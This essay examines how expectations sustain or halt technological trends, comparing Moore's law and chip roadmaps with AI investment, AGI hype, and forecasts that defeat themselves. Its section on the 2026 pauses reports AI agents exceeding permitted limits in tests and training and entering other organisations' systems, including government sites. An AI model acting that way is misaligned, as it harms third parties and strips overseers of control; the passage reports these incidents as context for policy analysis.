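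*Expectations in Technological Developments* (van Lente and Rip, 1998) describes how a forecast becomes an obligation. A chip company that expects its competitors to double the number of components on a chip in two years has to plan for the same, or its next product will be out of date when it goes on sale. The companies that make chip-making machines need years to develop them, so they design for the generation they expect their customers to want. Computer makers plan products around chips that don't exist yet. Once all of them have committed money, the doubling arrives roughly on time, and everyone expects the next one with more confidence. Even a company that doubts the trend has to keep up if it believes the others will.

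Donald MacKenzie generalizes the argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He thinks a technology often keeps improving along a regular path partly because engineers and investors believe it will. They put their effort where they expect progress and neglect the alternatives, which then look unpromising, as expected.

In the early 1990s, American chip companies began writing down their expectations in a national roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It listed what each future generation of chips would require and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that researchers and suppliers could see where to work. Companies also tried to beat the schedule, and in the late 1990s they went from a new generation about every three years to one about every two.

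Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would probably not count all of this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because his definition requires that at least some of the people involved don't realize their own belief is producing the result. The depositors in Merton's bank run, for example, think the bank was insolvent all along. British drivers know that they drive on the left only because everyone else does, so Biggs calls that a convention. Moore's law falls somewhere in between, because engineers who worked from a roadmap knew that it was partly a target.

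### What physics allowed

The main objection is that physics and economics made the pace possible. Making a transistor 0.7 times as long and as wide roughly halves its area, so twice as many fit on a chip. For decades, engineers could also lower the voltage as transistors shrank, which made them faster without making the chip run hotter. Smaller transistors were therefore cheaper and better, and companies would have wanted them even if Moore had never published a forecast. Moore's 1975 revision supports this view, because he changed his expectation to fit what engineers could do.

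Biggs proposes testing such disputes by asking whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. Nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry with different beliefs, but the later history helps, because the belief outlasted the conditions that had supported it. Around 2005, engineers found they could not keep lowering the voltage without too much current leaking through the transistors. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but it never sold one faster than 3.8 gigahertz.

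The number of transistors kept rising, though more slowly. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's two-year cycle had lengthened to about two and a half years. Intel had planned its next generation for around 2016 but didn't ship it in large volumes until 2019. The last international roadmap appeared in 2016. By then a new factory cost so much that only a handful of companies still tried to make the most advanced chips.

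Intel had strong reasons to keep to the schedule and had told its customers to expect it, but expectation alone wasn't enough to meet it. Most plausibly, physics set the maximum pace, and shared expectations helped companies approach it and coordinate their work. A coordinated trend can therefore look healthy to a forecaster until shortly before it meets a limit, because everyone involved is working to hide the difficulties.

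### How belief in scaling pays for scaling

Belief can sustain the AI trend in a similar way. Investors pay for data centres because they expect more compute to produce more capable models. Developers then use the new compute to train better models, which persuades investors to pay for the next expansion. Lenders acted on such an expectation when they financed Anthropic's data centres before its revenue was large enough to justify them. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's chart of time horizons has itself "presumably" convinced many people that AI investments will pay off, though they offer no evidence for this.

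AI developers also feel the obligation that van Lente and Rip describe. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that expects its rivals to continue therefore continues too, which confirms its rivals' expectations.

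AI has no common roadmap, but some companies announce targets. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). A forecaster can treat this as evidence of where OpenAI will spend its money. It is weaker evidence about when such a system will exist, since Intel also announced its targets publicly and still missed some of them.

Expectations can raise the amount of compute, the number of researchers and the supply of training data, but they can't change how much a model's loss falls when compute doubles. If investors lost confidence and compute grew half as fast, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that time horizons would also grow half as fast, even with no change in the technology.

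An investment bubble is a more worrying comparison. Biggs describes it as a prophecy that fulfils itself only for a time. Just after the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a return of 50% in 45 days. He made no profits, but he paid early investors with later investors' money, and each payment persuaded more people to invest. Investors' belief in high returns was correct until new money stopped arriving.

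The most important difference between AI companies and Ponzi's scheme is that the companies' models work and customers pay for them. But investors can still overestimate how much those customers will eventually spend, and growth in investment can't show whether they have. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that future revenue will justify the spending or that investors' confidence alone is sustaining it. If two more years of growth have a probability of 90% under the first explanation and 80% under the second, seeing that growth raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%. Revenue from customers whose money doesn't come from AI investment would be much better evidence.

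### Studies of AGI expectations

The sociologist Jens Beckert calls the expectations behind such investments "fictional" in *Imagined Futures* (2016). He means that when people can't calculate what will happen, they imagine a future and act as if it were going to arrive, not that their expectations are false. Business plans, cash-flow models and technological projections help them do this. An extrapolated AI trend can serve the same purpose well, because it gives the imagined future a date.

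*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies Beckert's idea to statements and documents from leading figures in AI. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. In deep hype, as he calls it, people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and investors stay interested for longer. He identifies nine areas of uncertainty that help keep the promise open, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, what it will earn and who will govern it. A vague promise also survives failure better than a narrow one, because its supporters can change what they expect the technology to do.

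The account fits AGI better than the trends in this field. A developer can redefine AGI after a missed date, but Kwa and colleagues' forecast of a one-month time horizon in 2029 can be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. His examples include a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and forecasts made much later by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Most of the differences are between forecasts by different people, so they don't show that anyone moved a date to please investors.

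Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, analyzes two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and far more hedged. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Altman and Amodei each distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, present AGI as the next step in human history, mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make their own companies seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

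Presenting AGI as the next step in history is the rhetorical move that matters most for trends. Altman sums up decades of competing research programmes and investment decisions in the words "deep learning worked", as though the result had not depended on anyone's choices. If readers accept this, continued growth seems to need no explanation, and it doesn't occur to them that people could choose a slower pace.

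Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied a wider range of authors. Of the 31 texts they selected, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, 13 were by enthusiasts, 10 were by people who feared catastrophe, 5 were by critics of both camps, and 3 presented several views. They found that enthusiasts and those who feared catastrophe both described AI as accelerating in one direction and concluded that people must act at once. The researchers think this urgency leaves less room for democratic debate, and they argue that such texts overstate the speed of progress. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since 2024, which weakens the argument about speed, but the point about debate doesn't depend on it.

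None of these studies shows that expectations caused the growth in AI. Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theoretical argument, and Barkett says he studied how the essays work, not how readers responded. All three start from prominent public statements, where confident language is easy to find, so it is impossible to tell from them how much investment would have happened without that language. Investors may have read the same essays but based their decisions on sales figures.

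Biggs describes how researchers in Michigan tested whether teachers' expectations affect their pupils. They checked whether the expectations predicted pupils' later results after allowing for earlier ones. Researchers could similarly test whether investors' expectations about an AI company predict its later compute after allowing for its earlier compute, revenue and model performance. If they do, the reason might still be that investors know something about the company that the data leave out. A sudden change in expectations with no technical cause would be more informative, but such events are rare.

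### Forecasts that work against themselves

In a footnote, Merton describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people change their behaviour because of a prediction and so make the prediction fail. In the equation for growth, θ is then negative.

The same chart can help to sustain a trend and help to stop it. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's time-horizon plot helped to spur advocacy for a slowdown, including by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compares the plot to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped to direct climate policy. Their statistical paper mentions the plot's influence only in passing and doesn't separate it from that of new models or news reports. Because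 a steep line can encourage investors while alarming politicians, nobody knows whether publishing the plot speeds AI up or slows it down.

A forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still be correct if people respond to it smoothly. Suppose that AGI would have a 70% chance of arriving by some date if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to enough restrictions to lower the chance by 0.4 points. Publishing 70% would bring the chance down to 42%. Publishing 50% would bring it down to exactly 50%:

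70% − 0.4 × 50% = 50%

Nobody has measured this reaction for AI timelines, so the 0.4 is invented. The example still shows that a forecaster who publishes an honest estimate of what would happen without the forecast can turn out to be wrong because people react to the forecast.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading developers interrupted some of their work after incidents in which AI agents went beyond their permitted limits during tests and training, and in several cases entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models, announced on 18 August, and says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests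 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

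The companies paused in response to what their systems had done, so these pauses aren't suicidal prophecies in any simple sense. Earlier warnings may have made the companies quicker to stop, but they would have had to respond to the incidents even if nobody had extrapolated a trend.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, comes closer to the kind of reaction Merton had in mind. Amodei bases his argument partly on where AI is heading, because he believes recursive self-improvement is beginning across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to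 slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The essay is awkward for Barkett's argument. He writes that the position of OpenAI and Anthropic pushes their leaders towards presenting AGI as inevitable, and that the leaders don't treat a different pace as possible in their essays. Two years later, both men publicly discussed that possibility. Barkett could reply that they still cast their own companies as the ones to manage the transition, and that neither had agreed to a slower schedule, since bringing in outside evaluators doesn't reduce a company's compute.

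The American government opposed slowing down. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his promise in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The United States had also just announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. By early October, developers had stopped particular activities and their leaders had called for restraint, but no government or group of companies had limited the pace of development.

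Short pauses barely affect a long trend. If time horizons were doubling every 131 days and a pause stopped all progress for two weeks, horizons would afterwards be about 7% lower than without the pause, a difference far smaller than METR's measurement error. A six-month pause would leave them 62% lower. Real pauses would have less effect if researchers kept working and new data centres kept opening, because developers could make up some of the lost progress afterwards.

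### What to state with a forecast

A forecaster whose readers may act on a timeline should state the timeline's assumptions about investment and policy. For investment, this could be a growth rate for training compute and the last year it is meant to hold. For policy, it could be whether the forecast allows for a long pause at a leading developer or a legal limit on training. Stating these assumptions keeps a warning from counting as a failed forecast if governments act on it.

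The forecaster also has to estimate how likely each set of conditions is, and expectations matter most in that estimate. Someone who expects compute to keep growing fourfold a year because investors are confident should check why those investors are confident. If their confidence is based on the same trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend will continue. Neither is a chief executive's prediction when it is also a plan or a pitch for funding.

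Luhmann thought that forecasts can only be provisional, and that their value lies in how quickly people can correct them. This is a reason to tie AI timelines to conditions that outsiders can check every few months, such as announced spending, data centres under construction, the length of any pause and new laws. A forecaster can then revise the date as soon as investment falls or governments impose a limit, before the effect shows up in the next models' scores.
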